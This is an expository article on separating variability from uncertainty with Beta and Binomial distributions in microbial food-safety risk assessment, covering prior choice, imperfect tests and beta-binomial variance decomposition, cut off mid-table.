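# Separating variability from uncertainty with the Beta and Binomial distributions: use in food-safety risk assessment and the dispute over aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

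## Variability, uncertainty and the two distributions

Risk assessors often have to predict a count from a rate that they know only from a small sample. Suppose a laboratory finds *Listeria* in 2 of 50 packs of cooked chicken from one plant, and a food-safety authority wants to know how many of the plant's next 1,000 packs will be contaminated. The sample rate of 4% gives an estimate of 40, but the true count will very probably differ from this for two largely unrelated reasons.

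The assessor can't predict exactly how many of the next 1,000 packs will be contaminated, for two reasons. The first is chance. Even if the assessor knew that the plant's rate was exactly 4%, the count would vary, falling between 28 and 52 about 19 times in 20. The second is that the assessor doesn't know the rate, and 50 packs are weak evidence of it. A plant with a true rate of 1% would produce exactly 2 positives in 50 about 8% of the time, as would a plant with a true rate of 10%, compared with about 28% of the time for a plant at 4%. The plant at 1% would ship roughly 10 contaminated packs per 1,000, and the plant at 10% roughly 100.

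More testing helps with only one of these problems. If the laboratory had tested 5,000 packs and found 200 positives, the assessor would know the rate to within about half a percentage point, but the scatter between 28 and 52 would remain.

The usual method uses a Binomial probability distribution for the count once the rate is fixed, and a Beta distribution for the rate. An appendix to the US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) applies the standard labels, matching "beta" with uncertainty and "binomial" with variability.

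### What the words mean

Variability means real differences between items, people, batches or occasions. More data improve the description of it but do not remove it. Uncertainty means lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity, and more data can reduce it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) defines the terms in nearly the same way, with variability arising from heterogeneity across individuals, places or time, and uncertainty being a lack of precise knowledge.

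Data cannot remove variability, but they can sometimes explain part of it, as FAO and WHO (the United Nations agencies for food and health) note in *Microbiological Risk Assessment Guidance for Food* (2021). For example, if an assessor knows which products the shops keep frozen and which they keep chilled, storage explains some of the differences in bacterial growth. The assessor can then model the two groups separately, although the differences still exist.

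The two agencies' earlier guidelines, FAO's *Risk characterization of microbiological hazards in food* (2009), treat variability as a property of the system under study and uncertainty as a property of the analyst. If one assessor has results from 50 packs and another has results from 500 packs from the same plant, the packs vary just as much for both, but the second assessor can be surer of the plant's rate.

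The word "uncertainty" is ambiguous because everyday speech uses it for both variability and lack of knowledge, and EPA notes that some technical authors have also treated variability as a kind of uncertainty. "Total uncertainty" is a clearer name for the two combined. The European Union's food-safety agency, EFSA, broadens the term differently, applying it to every limitation in the knowledge that assessors have at the time. Its list of common types, which FAO and WHO reprint, includes ambiguous wording, missing studies and doubtful assumptions about the form of a distribution. A Beta distribution derived from 2 positives in 50 packs covers one item on that list, sampling uncertainty. It doesn't account for whether the laboratory's method misses light contamination, or whether 50 packs from one week represent a year's production.

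Engineers and philosophers call uncertainty due to chance or variability "aleatory" and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge "epistemic". "Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a die. Bayesian Spectacles' *Aleatory Uncertainty and the River Rubicon* retells the story of Julius Caesar's use of the word in "alea iacta est". Machine-learning papers usually use the spelling "aleatoric", as does Baker's glossary entry *Aleatoric uncertainty*, which gives a coin flip as its example.

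The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of wind load on a building. The wind itself is aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from historical records, so their description of the wind is partly epistemic and improves as the records lengthen. The same applies to the packs, with the plant's rate in place of the wind statistics. Li and colleagues assign aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer, though Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the label depend on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty.

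### Three curves that look alike

The 2009 guidelines divide the field into three parts because they separate randomness from the differences between individuals. FAO defines randomness as the effect of chance inherent in the real world. The guidelines note that people debate whether true randomness exists or whether what looks random only reflects imperfect knowledge. In practice, modellers often treat any variation their model doesn't explain as random.

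All three can take the form of a distribution, and the curves look the same. FAO's *Quantitative risk characterization*, the chapter of the guidelines on numerical models, distinguishes them by the vertical axis.

| Kind | Meaning of the vertical axis | Example from the chicken plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-individual variability | Relative frequency | How the number of bacteria differs from pack to pack in a warehouse |
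| Randomness | Probability | How many of the next 1,000 packs will carry *Listeria* |
| Uncertainty | Relative confidence | Where the plant's one true rate lies |

The horizontal scale of a curve may not show whether the curve describes variability or uncertainty. A curve over contamination rates that peaks at 4% could show how 200 plants differ from one another or how confident an assessor is about a single plant's rate. Running both kinds of curve through one simulation produces a mixture, which FAO warns can be hard to interpret.

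Variability and randomness are easier to combine, because random sampling turns variability into randomness. FAO gives the example of chicken carcasses, whose masses vary according to a frequency distribution. If someone picks a carcass at random, that distribution becomes the probability distribution of its mass. As a rough rule, modellers can treat variability as randomness when the sample is far smaller than the population. For example, few people encounter the dangerous gut bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 each year, so a modeller can treat each exposed person's susceptibility as a random draw from that of the whole population. Where this is not appropriate, the modeller has to split the population into strata, such as by susceptibility or by producer.

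In 2021 FAO and WHO dropped the third category, leaving only variability and uncertainty, and chance now falls under variability. This makes little difference for the packs, because the count is random as a result of sampling from packs that differ, some with the bacterium and some without.

### The Binomial distribution

The Binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of successes in N trials, where a "success" is whatever the assessor is counting, here a contaminated pack. It rests on two assumptions. The trials are independent, so that the result for one pack carries no information about the next once the rate is known, and all trials have the same rate p. The probability of exactly k successes is then

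P(k) = C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The factor pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ is the probability of one particular sequence with k successes, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among N trials.

The binomial distribution has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), because each trial has variance p(1 − p) and the variances of independent trials add. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.04, the mean is 40, the variance 38.4 and the standard deviation 6.2, which gives the earlier range of 28 to 52. In a smaller example from the National Research Council, an event with a 15% chance of happening in any year has an expected count of 3 over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

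Contamination is often not independent between packs of food, and assuming that it is can cause large errors. Suppose contamination affects whole trays of ten packs at a time, with a 4% chance for each tray. The expected number of bad packs in 1,000 is still 40, but the standard deviation rises from 6.2 to 19.6. Unequal contamination rates can have a smaller effect. If half the packs come from a line with a rate of 1% and half from a line with a rate of 7%, and the packs are otherwise independent, the variance is 37.5, slightly below the Binomial value of 38.4.

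Independence also fails when the sample is a large share of the population, because each positive removed leaves fewer behind. FAO and WHO therefore describe the Binomial as the usual choice for the number of infected animals in a sample from a large herd, and name the related hypergeometric distribution for small herds. FAO also expects assessors to explain their assumptions in words a non-mathematician can follow. For a Binomial model, that means stating that packs do not contaminate one another and that the same rate applies to all of them.

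### The Beta distribution

A Beta distribution is a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it a natural candidate for an unknown rate. Two positive parameters, a and b, fix its shape. The height of the curve at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / [(a + b)² (a + b + 1)]

Three members of the family show what the parameters do.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% of the curve |
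|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 28.9% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| Beta(3, 49) | 5.8% | 3.2% | about 1.2% to 13.5% |
| Beta(30, 490) | 5.8% | 1.0% | about 4% to 8% |

Beta(1, 1) is flat and gives equal weight to intervals of the same width, so a rate between 90% and 95% is as probable as one between 0% and 5%. Beta(3, 49) rises steeply from zero to a peak at 4%, then falls away in a long right tail that pulls the mean up to 5.8%. An assessor who started from Beta(1, 1) would arrive at this distribution after seeing 2 positives and 48 negatives. Beta(30, 490) has the same mean but is much narrower and nearly symmetrical.

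A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so for a given mean, its width depends only on a + b. Beta(3, 49) and Beta(30, 490) have the same mean, but a + b + 1 rises from 53 in the first to 521 in the second, so the variance falls almost tenfold and the standard deviation falls to about a third.

The same formula can be used to find a and b when an expert or a published table gives a mean m and a standard deviation s instead. The sum a + b equals m(1 − m)/s² − 1, and a is m times that sum. In its discussion of rare events, the National Research Council uses a Beta distribution with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.10, which gives a + b = 11.75, or roughly Beta(1.76, 9.99).

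### Where rates occur in a microbial risk assessment

Most of the examples below come from quantitative microbial risk assessment (QMRA), which calculates the risk of illness from microbes in food or water. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, divides microbiological risk assessment into four components, and FAO and WHO use the same division. Hazard identification is largely qualitative and establishes which microbe or toxin is of concern in which food. Exposure assessment estimates how often the food carries the microbe and in what numbers, if necessary following it from the farm through processing and retail to the home. Hazard characterization describes the harm and, where the data allow, includes a dose-response model, a formula that gives the probability of infection or illness from the number of organisms swallowed. Risk characterization combines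 these findings into an estimate such as the probability of illness per serving or the number of cases per year.

Unknown rates appear in every component after the first. In exposure assessment the main one is prevalence, the share of items that carry the microbe, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen portion carries it. Prevalence can change at each step of the food chain, so one model may need several values for it. Dose-response work involves the probability that a single swallowed organism causes infection, the share of infected people who fall ill, and the share of ill people who die. The probability of illness per serving is also a rate. If servings are independent and share the same rate, the number of cases among N servings is Binomial.

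Not every assessment needs all of these. A Danish assessment that FAO cites attributed human *Salmonella* cases to different animal sources by matching bacterial types, without a dose-response model. When nearly every portion contains a microbe, exposure depends on the distribution of concentrations rather than on prevalence, as FAO points out.

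## Estimating an unknown rate from test results

The curve Beta(3, 49) describes what an assessor knows about the chicken plant's rate after 2 positives in 50 packs. It comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities using data. The assessor starts with a distribution for the rate (the prior), weights each possible rate by the probability of the test results at that rate, and rescales the curve so that the total probability is 1, which gives the posterior.

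### From prior to posterior

The height of a Beta(a, b) prior at a rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the Binomial probability of s positives in n tests is C(n, s) · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents. C(n, s) is the same number whatever p is, so it disappears in the rescaling, and the posterior is proportional to

pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

This is again a Beta curve, Beta(a + s, b + n − s), so the assessor just adds the positives to a and the negatives to b.

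Appendix A of *Human Health Impact of Fluoroquinolone Resistant Campylobacter*, the US Food and Drug Administration's assessment of drug-resistant bacteria in chicken, works through the case a = b = 1, where the prior is flat and the posterior is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Thomas Bayes argued for the flat prior in 1763 and Laplace used it in 1774. Whether it expresses ignorance is disputed.

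For the chicken plant, 2 positives in 50 are about three and a half times as probable at a rate of 4% as at 1% or 10%. Because the prior is flat, the posterior density is higher at 4% by the same factor. The posterior distribution is Beta(3, 49), which has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from 1.2% to 13.5%.

The posterior mean, 3/52 or 5.8%, is higher than the 4% of packs that tested positive. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having seen a events in a + b trials. On that reading, the flat prior counts as two earlier packs, one of them contaminated. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean (50%, with weight 2/52) and the sample rate (4%, with weight 50/52). FDA acknowledges that the flat prior is criticized for pulling estimates towards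 50%.

Splitting the data into batches does not change the final distribution. If the laboratory finds 1 positive in the first 20 packs and 1 in the next 30, the assessor goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 20) and then to Beta(3, 49), which is also the result of updating once on 2 positives in 50 packs.

### When no test is positive

The prior matters most when positives are few, which is common in food safety. *A Quantitative Risk Assessment Model for Listeria monocytogenes*, which covers smoked and cured fish, draws on surveys of raw fish. One survey, from Finland, found 0 positives in 35 rainbow trout, and two others found 2 in 45 and 2 in 46.

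Suppose a laboratory tests 30 packs and all are negative. Assessors who claim no prior information about the rate commonly use one of three priors: the flat Beta(1, 1), the U-shaped Beta(1/2, 1/2), named after Harold Jeffreys, or Beta(0, 0), named after J. B. S. Haldane.

| Prior | Posterior after 0 in 30 | Posterior mean | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 31) | 3.1% | 9.2% |
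| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(0.5, 30.5) | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Beta(0, 0) | None | None | None |

Beta(0, 0) fails because the product of prior and likelihood, p⁻¹(1 − p)²⁹, has an infinite area under it and so cannot be rescaled to a total of 1. Near zero the curve behaves like 1/p, so the range from 0.001% to 0.01% adds about as much area as the range from 0.01% to 0.1%, and so does each tenfold range closer to zero. With at least one positive and one negative result, the area is finite and the posterior mean equals the sample rate exactly, which is the attraction of this prior.

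An assessor might try to avoid the failure by setting the prior's parameters to a small number instead of zero. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), 30 clean packs would give a 99% probability that fewer than one pack in a million is contaminated, an absurd conclusion from so few packs. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, objects to such priors on the same grounds.

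Non-Bayesian methods can also fail here. FDA gives a frequentist alternative to the Beta, a "confidence distribution" found by drawing from a Binomial with rate s/n and dividing by n. *Spécification d'une loi de probabilité* (Delignette-Muller, 2012), a French course on food-risk modelling, gets the same distribution by the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples of n from the original sample with replacement. If the original sample contains no positives, the new samples won't either, so the method returns a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

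Analysts should also state which kind of interval they use. For zero events in n trials and a flat prior, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives two 95% intervals in closed form. The shortest runs from 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or 0 to 9.2% for 30 packs. The interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability in each tail runs from 0.08% to 11.2% for the same 30 packs and therefore excludes zero, the value that best fits the data.

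### Does a large sample make the prior harmless?

FDA argues that in its own assessment the data generally overwhelm the prior. That is a reasonable defence when there are many positives, but a large number of tests is not enough on its own. Delignette-Muller's course has an example with 4 contaminated lots in 4,000. The flat prior adds one notional positive to the four observed. The resulting Beta(5, 3997) has a mean of 0.125%, a quarter above the observed 0.1%. A Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives a mean of 0.112%.

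Kerman measures this effect by how much of the posterior lies above the observed rate. For 1 positive in 40, the share is 37% under Beta(0, 0), 57% under Beta(1/2, 1/2) and 73% under Beta(1, 1). The imbalance persists in larger samples if the number of positives stays the same. Kerman therefore proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which gives a share of 51%. This near-even split holds only when there is at least one positive and one negative, so it doesn't apply to the case of 30 clean packs.

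*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) favours the flat prior when no events are observed. The Rule of Three approximates the 95% upper limit as 3/n when n trials have produced no events, which gives 10% for 30 packs. Tuyl and colleagues show that the flat prior is one of only two common "non-informative" priors that agree with the rule. This will persuade someone who already trusts the rule, which derives from a standard frequentist limit.

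Winkler and colleagues think the search for a neutral prior is misguided in such cases. Every symmetric Beta prior gives a 50% chance that the rate is above 50%, which few people would believe of a rare event. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The older agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. They instead choose Beta(0.042, 27.96), a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%.

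That prior strongly affects the estimate, and someone who doubted that the new agent resembled the old one would reject it. But whether the two agents are alike is a specific question that people can debate. An assessor of cooked chicken can similarly defend a prior by pointing to comparable plants.

Erring on the high side can also be unsafe, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the Rule of Three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean from an informed prior gives 5.3%.

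No Beta distribution can give a positive probability to a rate of exactly zero, which matters if a plant may be free of a microbe. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) describes a remedy Haldane proposed in the early 1930s, a prior with a lump of probability at zero and a smooth curve over the other possible rates. If an assessor puts half the probability on zero and spreads the other half evenly between zero and one, 30 clean packs raise the probability that the plant is free of the microbe from 50% to 97%. This result depends heavily on the initial 50% and on the laboratory never missing the microbe.

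### A comparison on *Listeria* in smoked salmon

In *Uncertainty Distribution Associated with Estimating a Proportion in Microbial Risk Assessment*, Miconnet, Cornu and colleagues (2005) used simulations to compare the three priors above with a frequentist confidence distribution. They focused on low proportions and small samples, which food-safety assessors usually face. The methods gave different results for small samples, and the best method depended on the true proportion of contaminated products, which an assessor doesn't know. When there is no prior information, the researchers recommend Beta(1/2, 1/2) or the confidence distribution.

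When all 30 packs in a sample test clean, which prior gives the better estimate depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, nearly all such samples will be clean, and both usable priors give estimates that are too high, with a mean of 3.1% for the flat prior and 1.6% for Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the true rate is 3%, about 40% of samples will still be clean, and the flat prior's estimate will be almost exactly right, while that of Beta(1/2, 1/2) will be about half the true rate. The recommendation of Beta(1/2, 1/2) is therefore a compromise, and it conflicts with the preference of Tuyl and colleagues for the flat prior. No simulation can show which prior is better without assuming which true rates are common.

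Miconnet and colleagues then applied all four methods to packs of cold-smoked salmon contaminated with *Listeria monocytogenes*, the species that causes human listeriosis. They ran a two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation, with uncertainty about the rate within each factory in one dimension and variability between companies in the other. The estimate matters in practice. Pouillot, Miconnet and colleagues later assessed the same product in *Quantitative risk assessment of listeria monocytogenes in french cold-smoked salmon* and found that prevalence and the average temperature of household refrigerators had the most influence on consumers' exposure.

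A model with many factories can magnify the effect of the prior. Suppose ten factories each test 30 packs and find no *Listeria*. If each factory has its own flat prior, each estimated rate has a mean of 3.1%. The average over the ten factories also has a mean of 3.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point, which nearly rules out an average below 1%. But if the factories share one rate, the results can be pooled as 0 positives in 300 packs, and a single flat prior gives a mean of 0.3% and a 95% upper limit of 1%. The separate priors added ten notional positives to data that contained none. A check of a multi-factory model should compare the number of notional positives with the number of real ones.

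### Toxins in Italian clams

*The Bayesian β-binomial model to improve the inference* (Ciccarelli, Semeraro and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to test results with almost no positives. The tests were for algal toxins in striped clams from the Adriatic coast of Italy's Marche region, sampled from 2015 to 2024 at 49 of the region's 70 stations. Laboratories made 461 measurements across five groups of toxins. In 460 of them, the toxin was below the limit of quantification, the lowest concentration that the test can reliably measure. The exception was a 2015 sample with okadaic acid above that limit but below the legal maximum.

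With little earlier evidence to go on, Ciccarelli and colleagues ran the calculation with three priors.

| Prior | Prior mean | 95% interval for okadaic acid (1 in 95) | 95% interval for each other toxin group (0 in 85 to 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 10), "optimistic" | 9% | 0 to 4.5% | 0 to 3.1% |
| Beta(1, 1), "clueless" | 50% | 0 to 4.9% | 0 to 3.0% |
| Beta(5, 10), "pessimistic" | 33% | 1.1% to 9.9% | 0.6% to 9.4% |

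The pessimistic prior has a lower mean than the flat one but gives much higher estimates, because it is equivalent to 15 notional samples instead of 2. Five of those 15 are positive, compared with one real positive for okadaic acid, and the posterior mean is 5.5%, about five times the observed rate. The flat prior gives 2.1%, down from 17% after the first year, when the laboratory had 1 positive in 10 samples, and 2.9% at the end of 2023.

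The paper's conclusion that toxins rarely reach measurable levels in these clams is well supported, but several details would trip up a reader who wanted to reuse the numbers:

- The intervals concern results above the limit of quantification, whereas the abstract describes the probability of exceeding "limits" in general. No sample exceeded a legal maximum. For okadaic acid, 0 in 95 with a flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 3.1% on that probability.
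- The methods section defines the unknown parameter as the probability of compliance, but the results treat it as the probability of a positive. Read by the first definition, the "optimistic" prior would mean that only 9% of clams comply.
- In the last column the optimistic prior has a higher upper limit than the flat one. With the same data this is impossible, since Beta(1, 10) adds nine more notional negatives. The figures fit if the 3.1% is for the toxin group with 85 samples and the 3.0% for the one with 96.

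About 31% of the samples come from 2024, when an algal bloom contaminated mussels along the whole coast with okadaic acid. The clean clams from that year are reassuring about blooms, because conditions favoured finding toxin. But these samples all come from one bloom, and the model treats them as independent draws with the same rate as samples from ordinary years.

### Correcting for imperfect tests

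A Beta posterior built from test results describes the rate of positive tests. This equals the rate of contamination only if the test makes no mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a contaminated item tests positive, and specificity (Sp) the probability that a clean item tests negative. If the true rate is p, positives come from contaminated items that the test catches and from clean items that it wrongly flags:

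rate of positive tests = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

p = (rate of positive tests + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the chicken plant, where 4% of packs tested positive, small changes in specificity make a large difference.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 99% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.3% |
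| 80% | 95% | −1.3% |

At low prevalence nearly all the items are clean, so even a small false-positive rate can account for most of the positives. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) therefore treats specificity as the limiting factor in such cases. The last row shows an impossible negative value because the laboratory found fewer positives than the 5% or so that a test with 95% specificity should produce even in a plant with no contamination. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, treats such a result as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data. With only 50 packs, it could also be chance.

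Testing more packs with the same method doesn't correct for the test's errors. If the test misses one contaminated pack in five and never raises a false alarm, 5,000 tests at a plant with a true contamination rate of 5% will give about 200 positives. The uncorrected Beta distribution then gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 4.6%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimated from samples. Edwards and colleagues describe a rapid HIV test that was positive in 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for both lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error of 3.7 percentage points is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured in only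 32 uninfected people.

One way to include this uncertainty is to give sensitivity and specificity their own Beta distributions. *Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever*, a 2026 analysis of a viral disease of cattle, does this by repeatedly drawing pairs of values, correcting the observed prevalence with each pair and reporting the spread of the results. Alternatively, the assessor can use the formula for the rate of positive tests as the Binomial's probability and keep the prior on p itself. The posterior is then no longer a Beta and has to be calculated numerically, but it excludes values of p below zero.

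### Clustered samples, skewed samples and small lots

The update, like the Binomial, assumes independent tests. If the 50 packs came from five trays of ten, and packs in the same tray tend to be alike in contamination, they provide less information than 50 packs chosen separately. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 50 packs count as about 18 independent packs, and the 2 positives as about 0.7. The parameters of a Beta can be fractions, which FDA notes is convenient for weighted survey results. Starting from the flat prior, the assessor gets about Beta(1.7, 18.1), with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, nearly double the earlier 3.2. The adjustment is rough, and it requires a value for ρ, which is hard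 to estimate from 2 positives.

An unrepresentative sample is harder to correct, because the bias may not be visible in the data. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test, and they were on average younger and better educated than those who accepted. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled the refusers, which raised the corrected prevalence only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Such weighting works for characteristics that the survey recorded, but if a plant manager chooses which packs go to the laboratory, the assessor may have no record of how they were chosen.

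FDA's rule of thumb is to use the Binomial only when the population is at least ten times the sample, and Delignette-Muller likewise switches to the hypergeometric distribution when the sample exceeds 10% of the population. In one of her exercises, 2 of the 50 beef carcasses in a batch carry *E. coli* O157:H7 and an inspector tests 5. If the test is perfect, the hypergeometric distribution gives an 80.8% chance of missing both contaminated carcasses, and the Binomial gives 81.5%. If the inspector tested 25 carcasses, the hypergeometric would give 24% and the Binomial 36%.

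If a laboratory tests all 50 packs in a lot with a perfect test and finds 2 positives, the lot's prevalence is exactly 4%, with no remaining uncertainty. Beta(3, 49) would still be a sensible description of the uncertainty about the plant's long-run rate, provided the lot is typical of what the plant produces. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the question concerns the lot or the process that produced it before choosing a formula.

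## Predicting a count and dividing its spread

If the question concerns the chicken plant's process, the assessor has Beta(3, 49) for its rate and still needs a forecast for the next 1,000 packs. The expected count is 1,000 times the mean rate, or about 58. The spread around 58 is harder to calculate because it comes partly from chance and partly from not knowing the rate.

### Averaging the Binomial over the Beta

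If the rate p were known, the probability of k contaminated packs among N would be the Binomial C(N, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Since p is unknown, the assessor works out this probability for every possible p and takes the average, giving more weight to the rates that the Beta distribution makes more probable. Written in full, the Beta's height at p is pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b), where B(a, b), the beta function, is the area under pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. Dividing by it makes the total probability 1. The average is then

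P(k) = ∫₀¹ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ · pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b) dp

The exponents add, just as they do when an assessor updates a prior. What remains under the integral is pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and the area under that curve is another beta function, so

P(k) = C(N, k) · B(a + k, b + N − k) / B(a, b)

Averaging the Binomial over the Beta distribution of the rate gives the beta-binomial distribution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on risk at nuclear plants, sets out the same average for a series of coin tosses. To simulate the beta-binomial, the assessor draws one rate from the Beta, draws a count from the Binomial at that rate, and repeats. All N packs in a run must share the same rate.

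The formula also follows from going through the packs one at a time. The first pack is clean with probability 49/52. If it is clean, the assessor updates to Beta(3, 50), so the next is clean with probability 50/53, and so on. Most of the factors cancel, and the probability that the next 50 packs are all clean is (49 · 50 · 51)/(99 · 100 · 101), or 12.5%. At a known rate of 5.8% it would be 5.1%, because the packs would be independent. When the rate is uncertain, each clean pack is evidence that the rate is low, which makes long clean runs more probable under the beta-binomial.

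Cook (2016), in *uncertainty in a probability*, considers a treatment that works in 7 of 10 pilot patients and describes its response rate, p, with Beta(7, 3), the posterior from Haldane's Beta(0, 0) prior. The probability that the treatment works in the next patient is 0.7, and the probability that it works in both of the next two is 0.51, slightly more than 0.7² = 0.49. The probability of two successes is the average of p², which equals the squared mean plus the variance of p, here 0.490 + 0.019. Any uncertainty about p therefore raises this probability, even when the distribution is symmetrical, although Cook attributes the gap to the lopsided shape of the Beta.

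The gap is tiny for two patients and large for a hundred. If the response rate were known to be 0.7, Cook would expect between 60 and 80 successes in the next 100 patients. If the rate instead follows a Beta(7, 3) distribution, the range is roughly 30 to 100.

### The National Research Council's example

In the National Research Council's 2010 example, an event has a known 15% chance of happening in any year, so the count over 20 years has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Replacing the known chance with a Beta distribution that has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10 leaves the expected count at 3 but raises its standard deviation to 2.5. The Council considers this much doubt about the annual chance to be normal for the highly uncertain events that homeland security deals with.

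The probabilities themselves, calculated from the two formulas, change more than the standard deviation suggests.

| Events in 20 years | Binomial, rate known to be 15% | Beta-binomial, mean rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 2 to 6 | 80% | 57% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 10% |

The most probable count is 3 under the Binomial and 1 under the beta-binomial. The chance of 11 or more events is about 1 in 26,000 under the Binomial and about 1 in 100 under the beta-binomial. The expected count is the same under both, but a planner preparing for bad outcomes would greatly underestimate the chance of a high count by treating 15% as known.

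### Dividing the variance

The example shows that the Council's two parts, "beta" for uncertainty and "binomial" for variability, together give a wider spread than chance alone, without saying how much of the spread belongs to each. (The Beta can have other meanings, such as differences between plants, but here it describes doubt about a single rate.)

The law of total variance splits the variance of the count into a part due to chance and a part due to the unknown rate. Even if the assessor knew the true rate, the count would still vary by chance, with a variance that depends on the rate. The average of this variance over all the possible rates is the part due to chance. The expected count also depends on the rate, and its variance over the possible rates is the part due to the unknown rate.

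The arithmetic is easier to see in a simpler case with the same mean and standard deviation as the Council's. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 5% or 25%.

- At 5%, the expected count over 20 years is 1 and its variance is 20 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.95.
- At 25%, the expected count is 5 and its variance is 20 · 0.25 · 0.75 = 3.75.

The average of 0.95 and 3.75 is 2.35, the part due to chance. The expected counts, 1 and 5, each lie 2 away from their mean of 3, so their variance is 4.00. The total is 6.35, and its square root is the Council's standard deviation of 2.5. The Beta gives the same three figures, because only the mean m and the standard deviation s of the rate enter the calculation:

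part due to chance = N · [m(1 − m) − s²] = 20 · (0.1275 − 0.01) = 2.35

part due to the unknown rate = N² · s² = 400 · 0.01 = 4.00

Using the Binomial variance at the mean rate, 2.55, slightly overstates the chance part. The variance of one trial, p(1 − p), rises more and more slowly as p approaches 50% and then falls, so its average over a range of rates is below its value at the average rate. Over N trials the difference is N · s², here 0.20. Adding 2.55 to 4.00 therefore gives 6.55, which is 0.20 more than the count's actual variance.

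A forecaster who treats the 15% rate as known gets a variance of 2.55, which leaves out 6.35 − 2.55 = 3.80 of the total. Learning the true rate would reduce the variance by 4.00 on average. A published statement that uncertainty "adds" a certain amount to the spread could refer to either quantity.

Machine-learning researchers use the same division to judge whether the uncertainty in a model's prediction comes from noisy data or from too little training. For a single yes-or-no label, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes the average of p(1 − p) as the aleatoric part and the variance of p as the epistemic part, which are the two formulas above with N = 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that the method needs numerical outcomes. For categories, researchers can use entropy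 instead.

### How the share depends on the number of trials

For a Beta distribution, the share of the variance due to the unknown rate has a very simple form. Putting the Beta's variance, s² = m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), into the two parts gives

part due to chance = N · m(1 − m) · (a + b)/(a + b + 1)

part due to the unknown rate = N · m(1 − m) · N/(a + b + 1)

Everything cancels in the ratio except a + b and N, so

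share due to the unknown rate = N / (N + a + b)

The mean rate has dropped out. In the Council's example a + b is 11.75, and for the chicken plant it is 52.

| Beta distribution | N | Variance from chance | Variance from the unknown rate | Share from the unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.15, standard deviation 0.10 | 1 | 0.1175 | 0.0100 | 8% |
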